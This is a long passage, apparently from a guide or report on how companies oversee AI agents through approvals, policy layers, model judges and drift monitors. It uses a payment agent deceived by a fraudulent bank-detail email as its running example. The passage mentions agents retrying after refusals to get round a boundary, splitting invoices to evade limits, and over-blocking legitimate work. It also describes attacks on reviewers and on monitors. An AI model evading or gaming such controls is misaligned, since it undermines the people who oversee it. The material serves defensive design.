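A real clerk would probably also approve a larger share of the harmful requests than the volunteers did, because half of the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, which gave them reason to be suspicious. If a clerk does 60 reviews a day for 22 working days a month, and the company sees one fraud attempt a month, one request in 1,320 will be bad. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are this rare.

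The software that summarizes an action's consequence can make mistakes. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor correctly raised an alert at 107 of 120 points where an agent was about to break a restriction. It missed seven and reported insufficient evidence at six. The researchers want the screen to show where evidence is missing, so that the reviewer doesn't mistake missing information for a clean record. They also recommend checking the action again if its details change after the review. Otherwise the clerk could approve a payment to one account and the harness could send it to another.

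### How the reviewer can answer

If the clerk can only choose "allow" or "deny", she may be unable to express what she wants, such as paying the invoice but to the old account. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents has one mechanism for confirming a proposed action and another that returns control to the person, who can change the action's details or add context before it runs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* goes further and recommends that the person be able to inspect the evidence, modify the plan, pause the work, revoke credentials and restore a safe state.

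A refusal needs a scope too. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had an agent that tried another approach after several refusals, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. If the clerk refuses the change of bank details, the payment agent might create a second record for the same supplier with the new account number. She should therefore be able to refuse the account as well as the edit, so that the harness blocks any use of that number until somebody has confirmed it.

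For a change of bank details, four answers would probably be enough: approve, refuse, hold until someone has phoned the supplier, and block this account everywhere. The approver should also be able to attach a reason, which the harness passes to the agent. A reason such as "Phone the supplier first" gives the agent a next step, so it doesn't have to guess as it would after a bare refusal.

### Who reviews

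The person who gave the agent its task knows best what they meant, but they also want it finished. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described skipping reviews when they were short of time, so a clerk with a backlog of unpaid invoices is a poor choice to decide whether the agent should stop and phone a supplier.

The reviewer also needs to know enough to judge what is on the screen. Wang and colleagues point out that technical users can often judge a raw command but other people typically can't. In the deployments Pan and colleagues studied, people who knew the work usually did the final check. At one company, an agent recommended responses to technical incidents and engineers decided whether to carry them out.

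For the payment agent, someone in accounts should approve changes to bank details. That person should have the supplier's contact details, the authority to delay a payment, and no targets for how many payments go out that day.

A second reviewer adds more protection when the two reviewers are less likely to make the same mistakes. If each wrongly approved 24% of harmful requests, as in the best case in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve about 6%. More harmful requests would get through if both reviewers read the same misleading summary, or if the second saw that the first had already approved. The rate would be closer to 6% if one reviewer examined the email and the other phoned the supplier without seeing the first reviewer's answer.

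### When nobody answers

When nobody answers an approval request, the harness can treat the silence as a refusal, keep waiting, ask someone else, or go ahead. Going ahead is reasonable only for actions the company would have been content to check afterwards, and the agent had little need to ask about those. If the agent released payments when requests went unanswered, an attacker could send a fraudulent payment request by email while the clerk who approves payments was on holiday, and the money would be sent.

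Refusing the action at once is also wrong, because a clerk who is in a meeting for half an hour hasn't decided anything. The harness should report "no answer yet" as a separate result and keep the action on hold. If the wait is long, the harness has to save the state of the work. Meanwhile the agent can move on to other suppliers.

Agents can often wait for approval. Among 53 deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey, 66% could tolerate response times of minutes or longer, including 17% with no set limit. Invoices can normally wait for days. If nobody answers a request to change bank details, a workable rule might be to send it to a second reviewer after an hour and close it at the end of the next working day, with a message to the manager. A payment due that afternoon needs a shorter schedule, and the company may choose to pay a late fee rather than let a payment go out unchecked.

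A request can also go out of date. If the agent proposes a payment on Monday and the clerk approves it on Thursday, the supplier may have cancelled the invoice in between. The harness should recheck the account, amount and invoice before it pays, and ask her again if any has changed.

If unanswered requests pile up every afternoon, the company has too few reviewers or the agent is asking for approval too often, and the reviewers will eventually take shortcuts to clear the queue.

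### Approval fatigue

People usually clear a queue of approval requests by approving everything. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. This matters for any system that learns from past answers, because a long run of approvals may mean either that the agent was right each time or that the reviewer stopped reading the requests.

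*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents working with files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request contained too little information, and a few reports had both problems. For instance, one request was for permission to run setup.py, which looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains. Incident reports leave out sessions in which automatic approval did no harm, so these numbers can't be used to estimate the risk of using it.

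An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* gives reason to doubt that people will check requests more carefully just because an agent asks less often. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

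One group reviewed all 18 actions and approved 40% of those that went too far. For a second group, a model screened the actions first and sent the group only ten, including all seven that went too far, of which the group approved 46%. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, then answered an average of 10.9 requests and approved 67% of the actions that reached them and went too far. The third group's figure is only loosely comparable with the others, because its members saw only the actions their own rules sent to them and the researchers added some members without random assignment.

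Fatigue can't explain much of this. The study took about 11 minutes, and the people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. They seem to have judged many of the extra actions helpful. Of those asked about every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce the trip in public. Even when they are fresh, people approve too much if the action sounds useful and nothing in the request reminds them of what they asked for. Fatigue adds to this, but none of these studies measured whether the same reviewer reads the thousandth request as carefully as the first.

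Attackers can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. The Singapore Consensus cites work at Google DeepMind on possible attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them a harmless-looking summary. Someone planning to defraud the payment agent could first email forty trivial corrections to supplier records. A sudden rise in requests is therefore a reason to pause that kind of work and find out where the requests come from.

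### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses a much larger dataset of millions of interactions. The company could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but it could see only individual tool calls from agents that customers had built on its models. It sampled 998,481 of those calls.

Claude Code by default asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops). Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in when something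 goes wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, treats this kind of monitoring as one of four forms of oversight work, alongside setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent and reviewing its output.

The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped to have the user choose between approaches in 35% of cases, and to get approval before an action in only 11%. An agent asks when it is unsure, but a payment agent fooled by a fraudulent email isn't unsure, so its questions can't replace a checkpoint.

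The quality of the supervision is much harder to judge. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) separates three things that people often confuse: how well users think they are overseeing an agent, what they visibly do to check its work, and whether they find and fix defects in it. Its researchers planted defects in programming tasks so they could measure all three. Anthropic's interruption rate is a measure of visible behaviour. It doesn't show whether an interruption was necessary or came in time, or how many mistakes went through in the other 91% of turns.

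Several explanations fit the increase from 5% to 9%. Experienced users may notice trouble sooner. They may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, or interrupt more because they no longer catch mistakes at the approval stage. Many interruptions had little to do with safety. In 17% of interruptions the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since those with bad early experiences may have left.

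Anthropic's closest measure of results comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is good evidence that the agent needed less help. However, Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and a successful session can still include an action nobody authorised.

Applying the pattern to payments would also be risky. Programmers can test code and restore an earlier version, so if they step in late, they usually lose some time. In Anthropic's classification, only 0.8% of the sampled tool calls appeared irreversible. The payment agent releases money in 2.5% of its calls, and in the supplier case, interrupting it after 10:15 recovers none of the money.

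Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, argues that a legal requirement to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The ten-hour day in the supplier case supports that, but it isn't an argument against approving 60 calls out of 2,000.

### Standing approvals

The clerk can give an answer that also covers future requests, which is a middle option between reviewing every payment and reviewing none. GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex both distinguish a one-off approval from one that lasts for the session or longer. Because much of the work is repetitive, longer-lasting approvals can remove most of the requests a person has to answer.

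Choosing "always allow" also widens what the agent may do, often by more than the person intended. Suppose the clerk has approved thirty corrections to suppliers' postal addresses and clicks "always allow" on the next one. If the harness records this as permission to use the tool that edits supplier records, the permission covers bank details too. The fraudulent change then goes through without an approval request, and she has in a sense approved it.

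Wang and colleagues found that permissions mostly grow, because each click adds to them and hardly anything takes them back. They count only two systems that let people narrow an agent's permissions, Cursor (through its administrator policy) and OpenClaw. They also found few that show how far permissions have grown during a session.

It is less certain how often people would grant such approvals if given a clear choice. In the experiment with the simulated assistant, the group that wrote standing rules chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "always allow" for only 10. Fifteen excessive actions ran automatically under those ten rules, compared with 133 that the same people approved by hand, mainly because they gave so few standing approvals. But these participants set their rules calmly before the work began, and someone facing the fortieth request of the afternoon may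 grant standing approvals more readily.

A standing approval is safer if it specifies the consequences it covers and has an end date. The clerk might allow payments of up to £5,000 each to accounts that haven't changed for 90 days, with a limit of £10,000 a day to any one supplier, until the end of the quarter. If 40 of the 50 daily payments qualify, her reviews fall from 60 to 20 and her time from two hours to 40 minutes. She still reviews the five fraudulent payments, because the account changed that morning.

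Even a narrow approval can allow more than it appears to. Letting the agent update suppliers' phone numbers can enable fraud, even though the update itself moves no money, because the clerk relies on those numbers when she checks a change of bank details. Someone who first gets the agent to replace a supplier's number will receive her call. Before granting a standing approval, the company therefore has to ask which later checks depend on what the agent could change.

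The company should also keep a list of the approvals in force, showing who gave each one, when it expires and how often the agent has used it. Anyone who can stop the agent should be able to cancel these approvals too. A standing approval turns the clerk's answer into a rule that the harness applies when she isn't there, and the rule will catch only the problems she thought of when she wrote it.

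## Writing a policy layer that can stop an action

A policy layer applies rules like that one to every call, but people write the rules deliberately instead of accumulating them click by click. People still decide what happens, but they do so in advance. Whoever writes a rule has time to think, without a supplier chasing an invoice, but can't see the email that will arrive on the day.

### The path of a tool call

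Suppose the payment agent's model issues a call to release £4,800 to the supplier's new account. The harness, or a gateway between the harness and the tools, intercepts the call before it reaches the payment system. The policy layer collects the facts its rules refer to and checks whether the rules allow the call. The harness then runs the call, returns a refusal to the model, or holds the call and sends it to a person for a decision.

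Security engineers distinguish the policy decision point, which works out whether the call may go ahead, from the policy enforcement point, which lets it through or blocks it. An article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, argues that many companies have only the first. They can score risk and detect anomalies, but the work carries on because nothing in its path acts on the result. A fraud detector might give the payment a risk score of 97 out of 100 and show it on a dashboard, but if nothing between the agent and the bank uses the score, the bank still sends the money at 10:15.

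Companies can also create this situation on purpose. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a policy engine for agents with a trial setting, described in *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*. When the whole engine is in that setting, it evaluates every call and logs its decisions, but the gateway doesn't enforce them. This is a good way to try out rules, but if nobody turns enforcement on afterwards, calls that the engine logs as refused will still go through. The simplest check is to attempt a forbidden payment of one penny to a test account and see whether it reaches the bank.

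An enforcement point, like any stop in the harness, covers only what passes through it. AWS, for example, says its rules apply to tool traffic routed through its gateway. If the payment agent can also log in to the bank's website, it can bypass those rules and pay suppliers there.

### Which norms suit a rule

Companies often start from broad norms, such as "payments must be properly authorised", and have to decide which of them a machine can enforce. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a layered translation method that assigns each norm to the design of the system, to checks while it runs, or to later audits, with people handling the ambiguous cases. A norm is a strong candidate for enforcement at runtime only if it meets four conditions:

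1. The harness can observe the relevant event before it happens.
2. The rule is determinate, so it gives a clear answer.
3. The business can tolerate the interruption.
4. A review afterwards would come too late.

Koch applies the method to a purchasing agent. He rates a requirement for human approval above €5,000 as highly enforceable, and a requirement that supplier rankings stay fair, explainable and open to challenge as poorly enforceable.

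| Condition | Approval above €5,000 | Fair supplier rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Observable beforehand | Yes, the amount is in the request | Only partly, since bias may show only across many rankings |
| Determinate | Yes | No, people disagree about what is fair |
| Tolerable to enforce | Yes, if few purchases are that large | Doubtful, since someone would have to judge every ranking |
| Too late to review afterwards | Yes, once the order binds the company | Usually not, since the company can correct its ranking method |

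For the second norm, Koch recommends careful design of the ranking method, periodic audits, and human review of exceptions. A rule that no supplier may come first three times in a row would be easy to write, but it could penalize the best supplier and leave real bias in place. Koch's method is a design proposal that he says still needs testing in real deployments.

Rewording a norm that fails a condition can sometimes make it pass. "Pay only accounts that belong to the supplier" fails the first condition, because nothing in a payment request proves who owns the account. "Pay only accounts that our staff have confirmed by phone" passes, as long as staff record their confirmations somewhere the agent can't edit.

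### Rules for the payment agent

Three simple rules for the payment agent might look like this.

```
RULE payment_limit
  WHEN  the agent asks to release a payment
  IF    the amount is over £5,000
  THEN  hold it and ask a person

RULE daily_total
  WHEN  the agent asks to release a payment
  IF    today's payments to this account, including this one,
        come to more than £10,000
  THEN  hold it and ask a person

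RULE recent_bank_change
  WHEN  the agent asks to release a payment
  IF    the supplier's bank details changed in the last 24 hours
  THEN  hold it until the 24 hours are over, and alert accounts
```

The first rule misses all five fraudulent payments, because each is £200 under the limit. The second lets two through, because they total £9,600, and holds the other three. The third holds all five.

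Each rule reflects what its author was worried about. A payment limit guards against large mistakes, while whoever wrote the third rule had probably heard of this kind of fraud. The third rule still has at least three gaps. The hold ends at 10:00 the next day, so if nobody opens the alert, the payment still goes through, a day late. A patient fraudster could send the email three days before the supplier's next payment is due. And if the agent creates a second record for the supplier instead of editing the first, no bank details have changed, so the rule doesn't apply.

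Making the hold depend on the account number closes all three.

```
RULE unconfirmed_account
  WHEN  the agent asks to release a payment
  IF    staff have not confirmed this account number by phone
  THEN  hold it until they do
```

This rule doesn't expire, and it applies however the number got into the system. But a fake invoice for £4,800 from a supplier with a confirmed account would pass all four rules. Someone has to foresee that fraud too and write a rule to stop it, perhaps by requiring a matching purchase order.

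### Rules that need memory

The harness can apply the £5,000 limit using only the request. The other rules need earlier information, such as the day's previous payments or the date of the last change. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that the path an agent has taken should be central to governing it, and that ordinary access permissions cover only the special case where the path doesn't matter. The payment agent is allowed to edit supplier records and to release payments, so permissions alone would never stop it from doing one straight after the other.

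The memory has to come from a more reliable source than a model that has already accepted the fraudulent email. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), the policy layer builds its facts only from real tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's claims. *Sapien* (2026) describes an engine that records each permitted call when it finishes and checks the next call against that history. Another option is to check the company's current records, which would contain the date of the change no matter how many sessions ago it happened.

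### A policy engine in use

AWS's policy engine became generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Its rules are written in a language called Cedar. Each rule permits or forbids an action, and can specify who is asking, which tool they want to use and what the request contains. The engine allows a call only if at least one matching rule permits it and none forbids it, so it refuses any call that no rule matches (AWS, *Understanding Cedar policies*).

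The same guide shows how easily a rule can differ from the norm behind it. Its example company wants only an employee called John to process refunds, and only refunds of $500 or less. The published rule permits amounts below $500, so John can't refund exactly $500. Developers can also describe a rule in plain English and have the service translate it into Cedar. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service then checks for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. Those checks might miss the error in John's limit, because only the company knows what it meant, but a test with a refund of exactly $500 would reveal it.

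Standard Cedar rules depend only on the current request. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes an extension whose rules can also depend on the session's history. One example rule permits a sale of shares only if someone approved a sale of the same stock and number of shares within the previous hour. A company can use this kind of rule to add an approval checkpoint to an engine that otherwise only allows or refuses requests. Only people must be able to operate the approval tool, or the agent could approve its own sale.

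These rules can look back no more than 24 hours, so the payment agent's 24-hour hold just fits and a week-long one wouldn't. They also have three weaknesses that matter for the supplier case:

- The history covers one session, and the calling application decides when a session starts. If the agent changes the bank details in one session and makes the payments in another, the rule finds no change and lets them through. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* suggests a new session for each conversation as a starting point, and a longer-lived one where a limit has to hold across conversations.
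- Adding or updating one of these rules ends the open sessions, and the next session starts with an empty history. If an administrator improved a rule at 10:02, the engine would lose the change made at 10:00.
- The engine records a call's result only when the call finishes, so AWS advises waiting for one result before making a request that depends on it. An agent that sent the change and the payments together might get ahead of the record.

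The company could avoid all three by having the payment tool itself check the confirmed account in the company's records. The policy engine would still be useful for rules that span several tools.

### How well rules have worked in tests

The pseudocode above has the same three parts as a rule in *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), one of the earlier systems for enforcing rules on agents: a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's banking example, the trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or make the model reconsider its plan.

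The researchers tested the system on agents that write code, control household robots and drive cars, first with rules written by hand and then with rules generated by OpenAI's o1 model.

| Agent | Hand-written rules | Rules generated by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Intercepted over 90% of risky programs | Intercepted 87.26% of risky programs |
| Household robot | Stopped every hazardous task | 95.56% precision, 70.96% recall |
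| Self-driving car | Complied with the law in all 8 scenarios | Complied in 5 of 8 |

Checking a rule's condition took a few milliseconds. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The results with hand-written rules are impressive, but the researchers wrote those rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the tests. The results show that the system can enforce rules against risks people have foreseen, which is easier than anticipating what will go wrong in a new workplace.

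The share of dangerous cases that the generated rules missed is unclear. The AgentSpec paper gives their recall as 70.96%, which would normally mean they missed about 29%. But it also gives 95.56% both as precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and as the share of risky cases the rules stopped, which is what recall usually means. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of production systems, say that nearly 30% of the necessary constraints were missing. The recall figure doesn't show that, because recall counts cases, and a case can be missed because a rule is faulty as well as because one is missing.

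One generated rule didn't flag heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. Another banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a plant. For code, some rules protected only the sensitive files named in the examples and missed similar ones. o1 is an old model, and newer ones may write better rules, but any rule covering something the company left vague would still be a guess.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested rules for a customer service agent at a simulated airline, where the tools carry out any well-formed request even if the airline's policy forbids it. Without extra rules, 78% of the failures they observed with a cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, were silent, meaning the booking database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error. Adding four checks that read the database before allowing a change raised the agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%,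 and a second set of 750 runs on the same tasks produced almost the same gain.

In one task, which resembled the supplier fraud, a user gave false information to get a cancellation the policy didn't allow. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so at most once in 16. The check used the booking record, so it didn't matter how convincing the user was.

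Most of the overall gain came from that cancellation check, which blocked 161 actions, all correctly. A check on baggage changes was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks. Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested the checks on the same set of tasks, which may inflate the results. With a stronger model, GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they didn't repeat that experiment.

Yu and colleagues had a model turn the written airline policy into rules, then used ordinary software to repair or reject the faulty ones. The share of the agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The starting figure is 36.8% under a looser reading of the policy's requirement for customer confirmation. The agent also made far fewer changes with the rules in place, 116 instead of 353, but was no less successful at its tasks.

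Not every test has found a benefit. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) measured similar checks on the same family of tests and found no significant effect. These rules can help only where an agent would otherwise break them and the tool would let it. Reddy and colleagues also found no improvement in a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden requests.

### When rules block legitimate work

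Rules that a model generates can contain serious errors that a person would notice at once. In Yu and colleagues' work, the clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate users, until the user had been authenticated, so no conversation could get past it. Their software catches this kind of error by comparing each rule with the list of tools. Other errors show up only in use, so Yu and colleagues also replay the finished rules over transcripts of earlier work. One rule refused 95.9% of the calls it covered in runs where the agent had completed its task correctly.

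A sensible rule can also block legitimate actions. In a banking test, Yu and colleagues' agent could pay only accounts that the user had named or that appeared in past transactions. Injected instructions succeeded in 46.5% of attacks on the unprotected agent and in none with the rules in place. But the agent refused to pay a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. Its success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks the drop could be due to chance.

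At ten changes of bank details a day, the payment agent handles 220 in a month of 22 working days. If one is fraudulent and half of the genuine ones have a payment due that day, the 24-hour hold delays payment to about 110 genuine suppliers for each fraud it stops. Most companies would accept that, since invoices can normally wait a day. They would be less happy with a rule that refused every change that began with an email.

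AWS's trial setting counts the actual calls whose outcome a new rule would have changed. If the count stays at zero, switching the rule on won't disrupt current work. A zero count doesn't show that the rule would stop fraud, because there may have been no fraud during the trial. The company also needs to test the rule with invented fraudulent requests, preferably written by someone who didn't write the rules.

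Designers should also plan what the agent does after a refusal. On one airline task, Reddy and colleagues' agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts. *Sapien* returns the reason for a refusal, including which part of the request failed, which can help the agent find a permitted way to finish. But the reason can also help the agent evade the rule. If the harness tells the payment agent that payments over £5,000 need approval, the agent might split a £9,600 invoice into two payments. These would also stay within the daily limit, so the approval rule should apply to the whole invoice.

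### Exceptions and outdated rules

Some suppliers will need their money before the hold ends. In AWS's engine, a forbidding rule overrides every permission, so an administrator has to write any exception into the forbidding rule itself, as an "unless" clause. "Unless staff have confirmed the account" works well because the agent can't make it true. "Unless the invoice is urgent" would help fraudsters, who nearly always say it is urgent. Like a standing approval, an exception for one supplier needs an end date.

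Rules go out of date when the business changes. Suppose the company adds a `pay_batch` tool, but its rules mention only `release_payment`. If the system refuses by default, it blocks the new tool until someone writes a permission for it, and that person can extend the hold to it at the same time. If the system allows by default, all five fraudulent payments go through the new tool unchecked. Limits also go out of date. If prices rise until a typical invoice is £5,500, most payments go to a person and the clerk's workload returns.

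The first version can be quick to write. *Soteria* (2026) reports that turning the written policies for three sets of tests into formal rules took a few hours per set. The paper's audit of its own results found that some rules were encoded wrongly and others were missing. A company should expect similar errors and give each rule an owner who reviews it whenever a tool, a limit or the underlying policy changes.

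The rule-checking software can also fail. Reddy and colleagues chose to let a call through if a check crashed, so that a bug wouldn't block legitimate work. That is reasonable in a simulation or for reading an invoice. For a payment, the harness should hold the call, because a late payment costs much less than a fraudulent one.

### Written instructions mistaken for rules

Many companies believe they have a policy layer when they have only written instructions for the model. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 21 production systems let users specify policies, but that these systems tend to rely on plain-language files, which the model interprets. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code says that the program enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt or a project's CLAUDE.md file influence what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows.

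Instructions reduce violations but still leave many. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) put the policy in a frontier model's prompt and tested it with requests designed to cause violations. Forbidden calls still ran in 13–15% of those episodes. The agent also rejected around 9% of harmless requests, so relying on the model's judgement doesn't avoid over-blocking either.

An instruction in the prompt and a rule in the harness are easy to confuse because they can contain the same words. "Never pay an account whose details changed today" could be either, and the agent would usually behave the same way under both. An engineer can find out which one a company has by sending a forbidden payment request directly to the harness from a test script, bypassing the model. If the payment goes through, the company has only the prompt instruction.

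## Judging actions by their purpose: semantic-level controls

A company can enforce an instruction only if the harness can check it, and often the harness can't. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules people write in CLAUDE.md files with the controls built into Claude Code. An automatic classifier found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules, but judged against human reviewers' decisions, only about a third of those matches were correct. For example, the rule "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, and permission patterns don't inspect file contents.

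The payment agent's equivalent might be "change bank details only on good evidence". A semantic-level control usually relies on a second AI model, which researchers call a judge, to decide whether an action meets a standard like this or serves the task at all. The company doesn't have to foresee every kind of fraud, but the control depends on a model's judgement, which can fail in ways that a comparison of two account numbers can't.

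### Comparing an action with the task record

The task record is a stored statement of what the agent has to do, for whom and within what limits. It may be no more than the user's original request. *OSGuard* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, describes a check of this kind:

1. The agent proposes an action, which doesn't run yet.
2. The judge receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action.
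3. It answers "allowed", "unrelated" or "unsafe".
4. An allowed action runs. Otherwise the agent receives a short explanation and proposes something else.

Suppose the company's task record reads, "Pay approved invoices from existing suppliers when they fall due. Correct errors in supplier records." At 10:00 the agent proposes to replace a supplier's account number. The judge has no specific rule about bank details, but it labels the edit "unsafe" because the request came from an unverified email and nobody at the company asked for it. The harness holds the edit, so the five payments never go to the new account.

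The same judge could also let the change through. Replacing an outdated account number counts as correcting an error, and the email says the old number is outdated. The task record doesn't define good evidence, so the judge has to guess. Nearly all of the 220 changes the agent handles in a month are genuine, so "allowed" is a reasonable guess.

The result also depends on what information the judge receives. If it reads the email, the fraudster can try to mislead it too, perhaps by claiming that the finance director has approved the change. Without the email, the judge sees only one account number replacing another and can't tell this edit from a genuine one. The harness could instead give it facts from the company's own systems, such as whether anyone has phoned the supplier, if the company records them.

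Model judges sometimes ignore relevant facts. *LEANGUARD* (2026) enforced formal rules on agents' tool calls and then had a model judge review the results. An audit of 88 episodes that the judge flagged found 18 in which it had ignored trusted evidence that the customer's phone was abroad, so the rules had been correct to let the agent switch on roaming. Some of the judge's other flags concerned requirements that the formal rules didn't include.

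### Comparing the trajectory with an approved plan

The harness can also store an approved plan, match each proposed call to a step in it, and hold any call that doesn't fit. If the plan is to read invoices and prepare a report, the harness would hold a call to release a payment, even if the agent has permission to make payments.

The plan the clerk approved at 9:00 wouldn't stop the fraud, because the agent followed it. To stop it, the plan has to specify the important values as well as the steps. If the plan required payments to go to the account numbers on file at 9:00, all five payments would fail the comparison.

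*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) tested this difference. Its system, COBRA, commits the agent to a plan and also restricts the values and destinations the agent can use. One group of attacks kept the authorised action and destination but changed the value of a field, as the fraudster changes the account number. COBRA blocked every attack in the test set. When the researchers switched off the protection against a given group of attacks, some attacks in that group succeeded, so a trusted plan wasn't enough by itself. On ordinary tasks, COBRA succeeded 97% as often as the baseline, and it raised four false alarms in 138 harmless runs.

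Once the plan fixes the values, ordinary software can compare them, so this part of the control is a policy. Judgement is needed when the agent has a good reason to depart from the plan. For example, if a supplier sends a credit note at 11:00, the agent should pay less than the planned amount. The harness could ask the clerk about every such departure, but that would take up her time. It could instead let a judge decide which departures still serve the plan, but that would let some mistakes through.

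### Redirecting the agent

After a refusal, the agent has to find another way to do its work. A person can redirect it by amending its goal, or the harness can offer it a safe alternative.

The clerk amends the goal when she tells the agent to treat new bank details as unconfirmed. The harness should put this instruction in the task record as well as the conversation. The judge will then check later actions against it even if the agent loses the instruction, as happened when Yue's assistant shortened its conversation.

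Even when the clerk is away, the harness could block the agent's proposed edit and suggest a safe alternative: saving the new account number as a draft and asking the accounts team to phone the supplier.

The security company Check Point tested this approach. According to ETN, a Finnish trade publication, offering agents a safe alternative prevented attacks about as effectively as blocking dangerous actions, and the agents finished their tasks nearly as often as they did without protection. ETN gives no figures and notes that this was a research experiment, not a test of a commercial product. Check Point also has an interest in the result because it advertises a firewall as an "intent-aware enforcement layer" (Check Point, 2026).

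*MirrorGuard* (2026) tests a similar method, which adds a corrective thought to the agent's reasoning, for instance that an operation looks sensitive, and lets the agent continue if a check shows that the context is safe. With one screen-operating agent, it wrongly interfered with 5.13% of harmless tasks, while the rates for the methods it was compared with ranged from 2.56% to 84.62%. A method can achieve a low rate by rarely blocking anything, but the paper reports that MirrorGuard also resists attacks as well as a strict monitor does.

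Check Point would redirect an agent that is trying too hard to finish its task, but would immediately stop one that an attacker has hijacked. The harness may not be able to distinguish the two, since an agent that changes bank details because of a fraudulent email looks much like one that is being too helpful. The harness should therefore hold the payments before it tries to redirect the agent.

### Detecting drift

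*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tries to predict when a series of harmless-looking steps will end in a violation. In its simplest example, an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company.

Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn these into a risk level: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The researchers then used recorded runs to estimate how likely an agent is to move from one level to another in a single step. From "mild", it stays at that level 74% of the time, moves to "elevated" 13% of the time and goes straight to "violated" 13% of the time. From "elevated", the chance of a violation on the next step is 7%. The chance of a violation within two steps of "mild" is therefore:

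*0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 0.24*

Continuing the calculation to five steps gives a probability of 46.3%. The monitor calculates this probability separately for each type of task and intervenes when it passes a threshold.

The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated tasks. They used 285 of the runs to build the model and tested it on the other 72, of which 38 contained a violation.

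| Monitor | Violations detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Keyword matching | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Model judging each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Model judging with the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |

SafetyDrift gave an average warning of 3.7 steps. At the payment agent's pace, that would be about 52 seconds, which is enough for an automatic hold but not for a clerk to investigate.

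The detection rate is less impressive than it looks, because the type of task almost determined whether an agent committed a violation. Agents committed violations in all 100 research and communication runs and in 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only six of the 157 technical runs. A monitor that flagged every task in the first two groups at the start, without looking at what the agent did, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). SafetyDrift's rates are almost the same, so its monitor may do little more than identify which tasks are risky.

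The comparison with model judges is also unfair to them. The researchers labelled most steps using the same sort of rules as the monitor, which depend on which tool the agent used but not on what it sent. If an agent read customer data and then emailed a properly cleaned summary, that could still count as a violation, and a judge that correctly allowed the email would then score lower.

The payment agent would need different rules. If the company rated bank details as sensitive, the existing rules would treat every ordinary payment as a violation, because each payment combines sensitive data, a network connection and an irreversible action. Dhodapkar and Pishori's method would work with other rules, so the company could write its own.

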